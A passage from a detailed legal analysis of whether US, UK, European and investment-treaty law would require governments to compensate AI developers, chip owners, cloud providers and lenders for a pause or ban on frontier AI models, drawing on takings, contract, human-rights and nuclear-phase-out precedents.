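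How much the firm loses therefore depends largely on what happens abroad. If foreign developers kept training during an American pause, newer models could have overtaken the firm's model by the time it returned to the market. Even under a worldwide pause, customers might have found substitutes, and rivals would start training replacements as soon as it ended. The loss on the same model could be close to nothing or close to 100% of its value, and a court might have to wait until the pause ended to measure it.

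The government could also point out that the Court had reasons besides land recovering its value for refusing to create an automatic rule. Stevens also worried about rushed decisions, and that concern applies at least as well to AI, where officials would be trying to understand a new technology. The total-wipeout rule probably doesn't cover model weights anyway.

The better view is that *Tahoe-Sierra* still rules out automatic payment for a pause, but a court applying the *Penn Central* test shouldn't assume that an AI asset will regain its value. If a pause outlasts a model's useful life, the owner has lost as much as it would under a permanent ban, and calling the measure temporary shouldn't help the government. Chips fall in between because they lose value with age but can be put to other uses. Data-centre land is similar to the land in *Tahoe-Sierra* because it can regain its value when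 the pause ends.

### How to write a pause that carries less legal risk

Letting companies keep selling their existing models would be the most effective step. It would remove most of the loss in the table's middle column, but the public would still be exposed to whatever those models can do.

A fixed end date would also help. Stevens listed state laws that capped building moratoria at anywhere from six months in Colorado to three years in Michigan. A pause of less than a year would avoid the "special skepticism" he mentioned, but it could still cost the example firm half or more of what it had left to recover on its model. A short pause might also end before anyone had made AI safer. Congress could renew it, but owners could then argue that a series of short pauses amounted to a permanent ban. The Tahoe owners tried to raise that argument, but the Court declined to consider it.

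Congress should state why the pause is necessary and why it must last as long as it does. The agreement that governed building at Tahoe contained a finding that development had to stop temporarily because it might otherwise use up the region's capacity before the plan was ready. The findings in S. 4214 are mostly quotations from technology executives about AI's dangers and its effect on jobs. They don't explain why construction has to stop while Congress writes the other laws. Since *Lingle*, a court deciding a takings claim wouldn't ask whether the pause would work, but findings about a serious danger would support the safety defence that *First English* left open.

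The gold-mine order of 1942 is a useful model for handling hardship. It exempted small mines and let the others do enough maintenance to keep their buildings and tunnels safe. Any owner facing "exceptional and unreasonable hardship" could appeal by letter. Under an AI pause, a similar process could let a builder finish a roof or a company sell an ageing model for a few more months. The process would also help the government in court, because owners generally have to ask for an available exemption before they can claim a taking.

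The officials running that process would have to work much faster than land-use agencies do. In 1990 the federal claims court held that a 16-month wait for a permit was not a temporary taking. The example firm's model had only 12 months of sales left when the pause began, so it would be obsolete before a wait that long ended.

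## What if the government had encouraged the investment or signed a contract?

The Trump administration has spent nearly two years urging companies to build AI in the United States, and federal agencies buy AI services. If Congress then banned frontier AI, investors would say the government had misled them. American law gives that complaint little weight unless an official with the power to bind the government made a promise.

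Government encouragement can support an owner's investment-backed expectations under the Penn Central test, but it doesn't oblige the government to keep the law unchanged. The owners' best precedent is *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893). A company had built a lock and dam at the invitation of the federal government and Pennsylvania, and the state had given it the right to charge tolls. When the United States took the lock and dam, it had to pay for the lost tolls as well as the structure.

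The Supreme Court's *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923) explains that ruling as resting mainly on estoppel, a rule that stops people from going back on something they led others to rely on. But the government had taken over the lock and dam, so its invitation only affected how much it owed. That is little help to a company whose property nobody has seized. (Germany's Constitutional Court gave official encouragement more weight after the country reversed its policy on nuclear power.)

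### The savings banks' bargain

High interest rates around 1980 ruined many American savings banks, which had lent money for decades at low fixed rates and now had to pay depositors more than they earned. About 435 failed between 1981 and 1983. By 1985 regulators thought it would cost $15.8bn to close all the insolvent ones, but the federal fund that insured their deposits held only $4.55bn.

Regulators therefore asked healthy banks and outside investors to take over failing ones. Few buyers want a bank that owes more than it owns, so the regulators offered an accounting concession. A buyer could record the shortfall as an asset called supervisory goodwill, count it towards its required capital, and write it off over as long as 40 years. Glendale Federal took over a Florida bank whose debts exceeded its assets by $734m. Glendale's own net worth was $277m, so without the concession the merger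 would immediately have left it insolvent by about $460m.

In 1989 Congress stopped banks from counting this goodwill. Three of the buyers sued. Regulators had closed two of their banks for having too little capital, and the third, Glendale, had survived by raising private money. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), seven of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages.

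The government argued that its documents had only described its policy at the time. Justice David Souter found that implausible, because it would have been irrational for Glendale to stake its existence on rules that regulators often changed. He reasoned that the regulators couldn't stop Congress from changing the law, but they could agree to bear the cost if it did. He compared this to Oliver Wendell Holmes's example of someone who promises that it will rain tomorrow, who can't control the weather but can agree to pay if it stays dry.

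After its victory, Glendale waited years for damages. A trial judge awarded it $909m in 1999, but an appeals court set that aside, and the final award in 2004 was about $381m.

### Why the government's defences failed

The government relied on a rule that a contract gives up a sovereign power, such as the power to tax, only if it does so in unmistakable terms. Justice Souter and three other justices thought the rule irrelevant, because paying damages left Congress free to regulate banks as it liked. The rule would matter if the government had promised a company a tax exemption, because damages would refund the tax, which has the same effect as not taxing. Justice Scalia and two others thought the rule applied but that the regulators' promise was clear enough to satisfy it. Neither view had five votes, so a company that wants protection against an AI ban should insist on wording that would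 have satisfied Scalia.

The government also relied on the sovereign acts doctrine. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a New York buyer had bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department on the understanding that it would ship within a day or two of his instructions. The government's Railroad Administration then stopped silk freight, the price fell, and he lost $10,811.84. The Supreme Court dismissed his claim, holding that the government is not liable as a contractor when its "public and general" acts as a sovereign interfere with a contract. A private seller would have had a similar excuse, because it couldn't have sent the silk by freight either.

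In *Winstar*, Souter and two other justices did not consider the 1989 law "public and general", because a substantial part of its effect was to release the government from its own bargains. Members of Congress had said so during the debates. The three also reasoned, with Justice O'Connor, that even a general law excuses a party only if both sides had assumed the law would stay the same, and these contracts existed to deal with the possibility that it would change.

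A frontier AI ban looks more like the silk embargo. Suppose the Defense Department had agreed to buy $100m of frontier-model services from the example firm. A ban would end that contract, but only as a side effect of ending every similar contract in the country, so the firm would probably recover nothing for the lost sales. It would have a much better claim if the department had promised in the contract to pay if a ban ended it.

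A law aimed at particular deals would be riskier for the government. Congress once let some buyers of failing savings banks deduct losses from their taxes even though the government was already reimbursing those losses, and later took the deductions away. In *Centex v. United States* (2005), the Federal Circuit held that this breached the duty of good faith implied in every contract. If Congress let an agency make a deal with one AI developer and then passed a law to cancel the deal's benefits, the developer could make the same argument.

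### Oil leases and new environmental laws

In two later cases, companies paid the government for a right and a new law then interfered with their use of it. In the Supreme Court's *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States* (2000), two companies had paid $156m in 1981 for leases to explore for oil off North Carolina. They still needed permits, but the leases specified which laws would govern the applications. In August 1990, two days before the companies submitted their final plan, a new Act came into force that barred any approval for at least 13 months. The Interior Department told North Carolina's governor that the plan met all the old requirements but that the department could no longer approve it.

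Eight justices held that the government had broken its promise. The leases were subject to existing law and certain future regulations, and the new Act was neither. Because the companies asked for restitution, meaning the return of what they had paid, it didn't matter that North Carolina's objection might have stopped the drilling anyway. The Federal Circuit later upheld awards of about $78m to each company.

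The Federal Circuit's *Amber Resources v. US* (2008) applied the same reasoning to 35 leases off California. A 1990 amendment had given the state more power to object to drilling, and a court first applied it to these leases in 2001. The companies got back the $1.1bn that the original buyers had paid, even though some of them had bought their leases second-hand at a discount. But the judges refused to return about $727m spent on developing the leases, because that work had not benefited the government. The government never raised the sovereign acts doctrine, so the case doesn't show whether that defence would have worked.

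Justia's *NYCAL Offshore Dev. Corp. v. United States* (2014) describes a company that owned 4.25% of two of the leases and gave up restitution to sue for a larger sum in lost profits. It received nothing because it failed to prove that it would have made a profit.

These cases could matter to a developer that builds on federal land. Suppose the example firm paid $200m up front for a lease and spent $3bn on a data centre there. If the lease promised that only existing laws would govern the firm's AI work, the firm might recover the $200m after a ban, but not the $3bn. If the lease required the firm to obey all present and future laws, it would probably recover neither. A ban might not affect a lease that granted only the use of the land, since the firm could still run tool AI there.

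### What the government has promised AI companies

None of the government's public dealings with AI companies seems to contain a promise like the one to the savings banks.

| Dealing | What happened | Any promise about future law? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The White House set out policies to remove rules and speed up data centres | No |
| Executive orders, 2025 | President Trump told agencies to drop rules that held back AI and to issue data-centre permits faster | No, and the orders deny creating enforceable rights |
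| Federal land, July 2025 | The Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres | Depends on each lease |
| Defence contracts, July 2025 | The Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200m each | None announced |
| Intel shares, August 2025 | The government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker | None announced |
| Testing agreements, 2026 | Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models | None reported |
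| Review framework, August 2026 | Leading developers agreed to let the government review frontier models | Terms not published by early September |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies accepted safety controls and audits | None reported |

The defence contracts would protect the companies less than their size suggests. A contract with a $200m ceiling doesn't oblige the agency to spend that much. Federal purchase contracts normally let the agency cancel for its own convenience and pay for work already done, but not for the profit the company expected on the rest.

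GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes the testing agreements, under which the Commerce Department assesses models before their public release. The companies give the government early access to their models and, as far as anyone has reported, get no legal protection in return.

A company that signed the September accord could likewise hardly claim that the government had promised not to change the law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that the accord leaves room for federal legislation, and *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether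 to make it binding.

The accord might still support an investor's argument about its expectations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also backed more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). An investor who ordered chips the next week could say that the president had told the industry to build, but the government could answer that Sanders had unveiled his bill six days before the accord.

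The review framework is harder to assess because it hasn't been made public. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that the companies had agreed to it at a White House meeting but that the public would not see it for the time being. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates were still asking Trump to publish it on 9 September. Even if the framework promised to cover the companies' losses, they would have to show that whoever made the promise had the authority to make it. In *Winstar*, a statute let the deposit insurer guarantee buyers against loss. No statute plainly lets an official do the same for losses from an AI ban, and federal law generally forbids officials to commit money that Congress hasn't provided.

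The White House has also proposed a national policy framework that would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Congress had not enacted it by July. Even if it did, overriding state laws wouldn't stop a later Congress from banning AI.

Officials can take on a company's risk when they want to. In July 2025 the Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials, which mines rare-earth metals, a minimum price for ten years. A developer that wanted similar protection against a ban would have to bargain for it.

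### When a ban defeats a private contract

Most of the industry's contracts are between companies, and *Omnia*, the case about requisitioned steel, makes it hard to recover the value of such contracts from the government. The steel buyer claimed a loss of $990,000, but the justices reasoned that if the government had to pay, it would also owe compensation for an "appalling number" of other contracts that its wartime orders had made impossible to perform.

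The result is different if the government takes over the buyer's side of a contract. In *Brooks-Scanlon v. United States* (1924), officials requisitioned a ship under construction and took over the customer's contract, keeping the low price the customer had agreed. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the customer's contract rights. So if the government took over the example firm's $30bn compute contract for its own research, the firm could claim the contract's value. If a ban merely left the firm with no use for the computing, *Omnia* would apply.

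The firm and its cloud provider would then have to settle who bears the loss. A party can usually escape a contract if a new law forbids what it promised to do, unless it had agreed to bear that risk. This rule probably wouldn't help the example firm, because a ban on frontier training doesn't make it illegal for the provider to supply chips or for the firm to pay for them. The firm would have a better argument if the contract allowed it to use the chips only for frontier models.

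The firm might instead argue frustration of purpose, which can release a party when an unexpected event destroys the whole point of a contract. The classic English case is *Krell v. Henry* (1903), in which a man rented rooms in London to watch a coronation procession. He did not have to pay the rest of the rent because the procession did not take place on the days he had booked.

American courts rarely go that far. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), a tenant had leased premises in Beverly Hills to sell new cars, and months later the government restricted new-car sales during the Second World War. California's highest court ruled that he still owed the rent, because selling cars had become less profitable but not impossible, and the landlord had offered to let him run other businesses there. Justice Roger Traynor wrote that if a risk was foreseeable and the contract doesn't mention it, a court can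 infer that the party accepted it. The example firm could likewise use its capacity for tool AI, and its own warnings would make a ban look foreseeable. But the Supreme Court noted in *Winstar* that foreseeability is usually relevant but not decisive.

Large contracts also tend to have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when listed events beyond its control prevent it from performing. The list may include government action. But courts usually read these clauses narrowly, and many clauses don't excuse a customer from paying. CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to developers, told investors in 2025 that it earned most of its revenue from "take-or-pay" contracts, under which customers must pay whether or not they use the capacity.

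### Who bears the loss on the $30bn contract?

Suppose the example firm owes its $30bn in equal instalments over five years, and a ban takes effect on the first day. Other customers will pay 40% of the contract price for the same capacity, and the firm's chips would resell for 40% of what they cost. In one version of the contract, the firm must pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it, but may rent it to others. In another, the firm can end the contract on six months' notice if a new law bans frontier training.

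| | Take-or-pay clause | Exit clause for a change in law |
|---|---|---|
| The firm pays the provider | $30bn | $3bn |
| The firm earns by renting out capacity | $12bn | $1.2bn |
| The firm's loss | $18bn | $1.8bn |
| The provider's income from new customers | None | $10.8bn |
| The provider's loss of income | None | $16.2bn |

The total loss is $18bn under both versions. The clause determines who bears it, so a government would have to read the contracts to know which companies a ban would endanger. If all frontier developers gave up their capacity at the same time and other customers paid only 10% of the contract price, the total would rise to $27bn.

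A take-or-pay clause protects the provider only if its customer can pay. The example firm has a $50bn tool AI business and could probably survive an $18bn loss. A developer with no other business would have $8bn from selling its own chips and $12bn from renting out the capacity, but would owe $30bn. It would probably go bankrupt, and the provider would have to share what was left with the other creditors.

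Lenders could then lose money too. Suppose the provider had borrowed $12bn to build the data centre and had to repay $2.4bn of it each year. If the firm used the exit clause, the new customers would pay the provider $2.4bn a year, leaving nothing for interest, electricity or staff. The lender could seize the chips, but it would be selling them when everyone else was too.

Some deals already divide this risk. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl arranged about $27bn of financing for a data centre in Louisiana. Meta can stop renting the site after four years, but it has guaranteed investors a minimum value for the site if it leaves. If a ban made Meta leave, it could bear much of the loss under that guarantee.

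Lenders would have little chance of recovering their losses from the government unless it seized the property securing their loans. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), suppliers had a legal claim on unfinished Navy boats because the builder hadn't paid them. The government took ownership of the boats, which made the claim unenforceable, and the Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate the suppliers. A lender with a claim on AI chips could cite *Armstrong* if the government confiscated them. If a ban only lowered the chips' value, the lender would have the same difficulty as the buyer in *Omnia*.

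## Would UK or European law require compensation?

No European court has decided whether a ban on AI models requires compensation. European courts are more likely to ask whether a law treats the owner fairly overall, including whether it provides compensation, whereas American courts ask whether the government has taken something. Most of the relevant European law comes from the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds more than 40 countries, including Britain and every member of the European Union. Owners who lose in their national courts can go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

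### When the Convention requires payment

Article 1 of the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions. It lets a government take property in the public interest or control how people use it. A government that takes property must normally pay the owner. *James v. United Kingdom* (1986) concerned a law that let long-term tenants buy their homes from an aristocratic estate. The European Court of Human Rights said that taking property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value would usually be disproportionate, but that the amount can be below market value if the law is part of a social or economic reform.

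Whether a law takes property or only controls its use, it must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's. If it only controls use, the lack of compensation is one factor among several in that balance. In *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982), Stockholm had permission to expropriate two properties but never did so. The owners could not build while they waited, in one case for 23 years, and the court found a violation even though Sweden had not taken the properties. A company under an AI pause with no end date could cite that case.

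The Convention protects intangible possessions as well as physical ones. UK Human Rights Blog's *Protocol 1 Article 1* lists company shares, patents, business goodwill and a licence to serve alcohol. Model weights would very probably qualify, because they have economic value. Future income counts only if the owner has already earned it or has an enforceable claim to it. Much of the example firm's $150bn loss would therefore fall outside the Convention.

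The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects property. Article 17 requires "fair compensation" in good time for people deprived of possessions, and allows laws to regulate the use of property as far as the general interest requires. The Charter would bind the EU if the EU itself banned frontier AI. It would probably also bind a member state that did so, because a national ban would restrict trade in products that the AI Act already regulates. The UK Parliament removed the Charter from domestic law when the UK left the EU.

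EU law doesn't always require compensation, even when a government orders property destroyed. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), decided before the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights became binding, Scottish fish farms had to destroy stock because of contagious diseases. The EU's Court of Justice held that the farms had no right to compensation, partly because the measures were urgent and fish farming carries known commercial risks. A government would compare a dangerous model to the infected fish. The owner would reply that vets can test fish for a virus, but no comparable test can show that a model is dangerous.

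### How judges test whether a ban is proportionate

British judges usually follow four steps, which Lord Reed set out in *Bank Mellat v. HM Treasury* (2013):

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to that aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have achieved it without an unacceptable loss of effectiveness?
4. Do the benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected?

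The Treasury shut an Iranian bank out of Britain's financial markets to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court ruled against the Treasury for singling out the bank without a good explanation of why others posed less of a risk. An AI developer could use the same argument if a minister shut down its model but left similar models running.

At the second step, a British court would have to consider whether the ban would work, which an American court deciding a takings claim would not. The company could argue that people in Britain could still use models hosted abroad, an objection the government itself has raised to a kill switch. But judges give legislatures wide discretion on scientific and economic questions, and a government could reasonably say that a national ban is a first step towards an international one.

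### What a British court could do

A British court cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, it must interpret that Act in a way that respects the European Convention on Human Rights if it can. If it can't, it can declare the Act incompatible with the Convention, but the declaration leaves the Act in force and gives the owner no money. The owner would then have to apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which can order the British government to pay but often takes years.

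Parliament can also abolish a right to compensation after a court has recognised it. British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese, much as the US Army did in *Caltex*. In 1964 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the government had to pay. The next year Parliament passed the War Damage Act, which cancelled the right retroactively. This happened before the Human Rights Act, and the owner of an AI model could now at least apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

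Owners are better protected against ministers than against Parliament. A court can cancel a minister's order or regulations, and can award damages if the minister breached the owner's rights and could have acted differently. In 2011 the government proposed to bring forward a cut in solar subsidies, and installers lost work. In *Breyer Group v. Department of Energy and Climate Change* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that the installers' signed contracts were possessions, unlike contracts they only hoped to win, and that the government could be liable for interfering with the signed contracts.

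### Handguns, hunting and cigarette packets

In March 1996 a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, Scotland. Parliament banned almost all private handguns the following year. Owners had to hand them in, and the government paid for guns, ammunition and accessories that had no other use. The government estimated that the payments would total about £120m, according to a European Court of Human Rights decision on claims by other owners.

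Gun dealers could claim compensation for their stock but not for lost trade. In *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Limited v. The United Kingdom* (2000), a firearms company complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the ban had destroyed much of its business. The judges rejected the complaint without a full hearing. They treated the business's fall in value as mainly a loss of future income, which the Convention doesn't protect, and held that Parliament had wide discretion over which losses to compensate.

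*Ian Edgar* is the closest European precedent for an AI ban, because Parliament made a legal product illegal after deciding it was too dangerous. The case would help the government against a claim for the example firm's whole frontier business. It is weaker support for paying nothing, since Parliament did pay for the guns.

A government can sometimes ban an activity without paying compensation. Scotland banned hunting wild mammals with dogs in 2002, and England and Wales did so in 2004, with nothing paid to people who had made a living from it. The European Court of Human Rights (2009) rejected two challenges to the bans. It reasoned that any ban on an activity will hurt people whose businesses or jobs depend on it, and that national legislatures should generally decide which losses to compensate. Owners could keep their horses, dogs and land, so the bans controlled the use of these possessions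 without taking them away.

From May 2016, tobacco companies in the UK had to sell cigarettes in drab, standardised packs, with the brand name in plain type and no logo. They argued that the government had in effect confiscated their trade marks. The Court of Appeal ruled that November that the government didn't have to compensate them. It treated the rules as a control on the use of the marks, because the companies still owned them and could print their brand names on the packs. The High Court judge had gone further, finding the public health case strong enough to justify paying nothing even if the government had taken the marks.

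Companies sometimes win without showing that the government took their property. Hungary turned tobacco sales into a state-controlled monopoly in 2013, and a family grocery lost a licence that had brought in about a third of its turnover. In *Vékony v. Hungary* (2015), the Strasbourg court treated this as a control on the use of property but still found a violation, because the shop got no compensation and the process for awarding new licences was arbitrary. But other shops could still sell tobacco, whereas a general AI ban would apply to everyone.

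### Germany's nuclear reversal

The largest European payment for a ban of this kind went to the owners of German nuclear power stations. In 2002 Germany decided to phase out nuclear power. It capped the electricity each reactor could still generate, based on an operating life of about 32 years, and let companies transfer unused amounts between reactors.

Angela Merkel's government changed course in late 2010, calling nuclear power a "bridging technology". It raised the plants' output limits enough to keep each one open for an average of 12 more years, according to Wilhelm and Grittmann (2016). A few months later, an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima disaster in Japan. Merkel ordered eight older reactors to shut for three months, then decided that they could not restart. She did both without independent advice on their safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Court backs German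 utilities' compensation claim* (2016). In July 2011, parliament cancelled the extra output and for the first time set a closing date for every remaining reactor, the last in 2022.

E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state company Vattenfall challenged Germany's nuclear phase-out law in the Federal Constitutional Court, the country's highest court. *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) upheld most of the law. The court held that parliament had not expropriated the companies, because under the German constitution expropriation requires the state to acquire the property for itself or someone else. It also held that parliament could react to Fukushima without new evidence about the safety of German reactors. That would help a European government that banned frontier AI after an accident in another country.

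But a law that only limits property can still breach the German constitution if the burden is unfair. The companies had lost three things, and the court treated each differently.

| What the companies lost | The 2016 ruling | Paid under the 2021 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output granted in 2010 | No right to payment | Nothing |
| Output granted in 2002 that some companies could no longer use in time | Breach of the right to property | About €2.29bn |
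| Investments made because of the 2010 extension | Breach, because the law offered no compensation | About €0.14bn |

The output rights shared the constitutional protection of the reactors, although they were not separate property. The amounts granted in 2002 deserved more protection than the 2010 extension because they were part of the bargain under which the companies had accepted a phase-out. The extension was a political decision that had cost the companies nothing, but it had encouraged them to spend money on their plants. The court protected what they had spent in good faith in the few months before the reversal.

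Parliament had until mid-2018 to correct the breaches. The law it passed depended on a formal decision that the European Commission never made, so the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the law had never taken effect. The law would have been inadequate anyway, because it required companies to try to sell their unused output to competitors before claiming compensation but didn't specify what terms they had to accept.

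The German government agreed in March 2021, ten years after Fukushima, to pay about €2.43bn. Vattenfall received €1.425bn, RWE €880m, EnBW €80m and E.ON €42.5m. In return, the companies dropped their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's investment-treaty claim.

Only about 6% of the settlement was for investments that the 2010 law had encouraged. The rest was for a fixed allowance set by statute, and no European AI developer has anything comparable. A developer might have an equivalent if a future law licensed its model for, say, three years and parliament then banned the model after one. The investment ruling could help more companies, but they would need a more definite commitment than ministers' general support for AI. A company that upgraded a data centre because a new law had guaranteed it ten years of operation would have a good claim to recover what it had spent, but not the profit it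 had expected.

### The Dutch coal ban

The Netherlands passed a law in December 2019 that banned burning coal for electricity. The newest plants, which had opened in 2015 and 2016, could keep burning coal until 2030. The German energy companies RWE and Uniper each owned one of these plants and sued for compensation. RWE sought about €1.4bn.

The Hague District Court rejected their claims in November 2022. It accepted that the ban interfered with their property but held that the ban struck a fair balance. The companies had about ten years to earn back some of their money or convert the plants to other fuels, such as wood. They should also have known when they decided to build that governments would have to cut carbon emissions and might restrict coal. AI developers who warned about the dangers of their own products would probably find it even harder to persuade a European court that they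 could not have foreseen a ban.

The Dutch government did pay one owner, Vattenfall, €52.5m when it made the company close its Hemweg plant in Amsterdam almost immediately, about five years before other old plants had to stop using coal. This difference suggests that a government can give owners a longer transition instead of money.

The length of an adequate transition period depends on how long the property lasts. If a coal plant lasts 40 years, a ten-year transition is a quarter of its life. For the example firm's newest model, which has an 18-month life, a quarter is four and a half months.

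### A British ban or a power to stop models?

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September 2026 asking him to support Alex Sobel's superintelligence bill. The government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Later that month, AI minister Narayan told a Commons committee that the government was still considering "the full range of potential interventions" (Narayan, 2026).

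In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its own report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt the deployment of a model. It also points out that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the government had already proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

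On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that humans must always keep control of AI and called for an international agreement, which he wants to name the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles for the agreement, including independent checks on developers, but does not propose a ban. Burnham has also quoted official advice that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). If Parliament passed a ban, government lawyers could cite such advice to show that the ban had a serious aim.

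Britain therefore looks more likely to adopt a power to stop particular models than a general ban. Such a power would cost the industry less, but the owners of those models would have better legal remedies, because they would be challenging a minister's decision rather than an Act of Parliament.

### What the example firm could claim

Suppose the example firm runs its newest model from Britain. When a ban becomes law, the model is six months old and the firm still has $2.7bn of its training costs to recover.

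| What the law requires | Training cost never recovered | Would the government probably have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop running the model after 12 months | Nothing | No |
| Stop after three months but keep the weights, as in the British bill | $2bn | Probably not, as a control on use |
| Delete the weights at once | $2.7bn | Uncertain |
| Hand the weights to the government at once | $2.7bn | Normally yes, as a deprivation |

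If the firm argued that three months is too short, the hunting and tobacco cases suggest that judges would accept Parliament's decision. Three months is a sixth of the model's commercial life, the firm keeps the weights, and the aim is to protect national security. The firm would have a better argument about a data centre with no other use, since three months is a tiny part of a building's life.

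Immediate deletion of model weights is the hardest case. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), British authorities had seized and destroyed copies of a schoolbook that a court had found obscene. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the publisher had permanently lost his property, but treated the loss as a control on use because governments may destroy things that a court has lawfully judged illegal and dangerous. The ruling would help the British government defend destroying weights after a conviction.

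A company that had broken no law could argue that its case differs from *Handyside*. It could say that sealed storage would be less intrusive, and point out that ControlAI's draft lets owners keep models they have switched off. The government would have to explain why storage wasn't safe enough. It could cite the risk of theft, and would have a much stronger case if tests had shown that the particular model was dangerous. Without such evidence, the handgun scheme would be a difficult precedent for the government, because Parliament paid law-abiding owners for what they had to give up.

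Ministers' powers under the draft could also lead to claims. The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice if they reasonably believed a company was likely to break the law, and the draft sets no maximum length for the notice. Two consecutive six-month emergency directions would use up all 12 months that the example firm's model had left. Before issuing or renewing a direction, the Home Secretary would have to consider whether a less restrictive measure would be enough, which is close to the third step in *Bank Mellat*. If the Home Secretary ignored an obvious alternative, such as disabling one dangerous capability, a court could cancel the direction and might award damages.

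Cloud companies could have the best claim. The draft's forfeiture rule covers hardware used in an offence, but doesn't require the offender to own it. If a developer secretly trained a banned model on rented chips, the cloud company could lose those chips although it had done nothing wrong. In *B.K.M. Lojistik v. Slovenia* (2017), Slovenia confiscated a Turkish haulage company's lorry after a driver used it to smuggle heroin without the company's knowledge. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the company had no effective way to get the lorry back or receive compensation.

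## Could foreign investors claim under investment treaties?

Foreign owners who would lose in national courts may still be able to seek compensation under an investment treaty. In these treaties, governments promise to treat each other's investors fairly, and most of the treaties let an investor take a government to an international tribunal. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a law firm's note for investors, counts at least 2,608 investment agreements in force. No tribunal has published a ruling on a ban on AI models.

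### How a claim works

The investor first notifies the government of the dispute and usually has to allow several months for talks. If the talks fail, each side appoints one arbitrator, and a third presides. Many treaties don't require the investor to try the national courts first. Arbitrators normally award money and leave the law in force. More than 150 countries have agreed to enforce awards made through ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre. The loser can't appeal an ICSID award but can ask for annulment on narrow grounds, such as that the arbitrators exceeded their powers.

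A ban would invite two main claims. One is indirect expropriation, which usually requires the investor to have lost substantially all the value or use of an investment. The other is that the government failed to give the investor "fair and equitable treatment". This claim covers arbitrary or secretive conduct and, under many treaties, breaking promises on which the investor relied. An investor can win it after a much smaller loss. Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (*Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, 2026) report that almost 95% of investment treaties contain some version of the fair and equitable treatment standard.

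In *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, Eftekhar (2026) expects AI companies to bring both claims. A company that invested in a country with no AI rules could argue that strict new rules frustrate its legitimate expectations. But tribunals have usually required more than the absence of a rule to find an expectation legitimate.

### Bans that cost governments nothing

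The government's main defence is the police power, which international law also recognises. The leading case concerns MTBE, a petrol additive that California banned after it polluted the state's water. Methanex, a Canadian company that made methanol, an ingredient in MTBE, claimed about $970m from the United States, according to *Nafta Chapter Eleven Arbitral Tribunal* (2017). It alleged that California's governor had acted to help an American ethanol company that donated to his campaign.

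Methanex lost, and had to pay about $4.1m towards the government's costs. The arbitrators held in *Methanex v. US, Final Award* (2005) that they lacked jurisdiction because the ban was not closely enough connected to Methanex. They added that the claim would have failed anyway, because a non-discriminatory rule made for a public purpose and with due process is not expropriation unless the government had specifically committed to the investor not to make such a rule. Methanex had received no such commitment, knew that American governments often restricted chemicals, and employed its own lobbyists. AI companies also employ many lobbyists, but American governments have no comparable history of banning software.

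Chemtura, an American company, sold seed treatments in Canada containing lindane, a pesticide first registered there in 1938. Canada's pesticide regulator reviewed the health risks and cancelled the company's registrations in 2001. The Government of Canada's *NAFTA* page on the case records that Chemtura claimed $78.6m, lost on every point in 2010 and had to pay C$2.9m in costs. The tribunal held that the ban was a valid use of the police power, and that in any case it hadn't substantially deprived Chemtura of its Canadian business, where lindane products made up only about 18% of net sales.

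The *Chemtura* tribunal refused to set a percentage threshold for substantial deprivation. It noted that a company might lose an entire building or line of business that is only part of its holdings in a country. So the denominator problem exists in treaty law too, and the example firm would again want to treat its frontier business as a separate investment.

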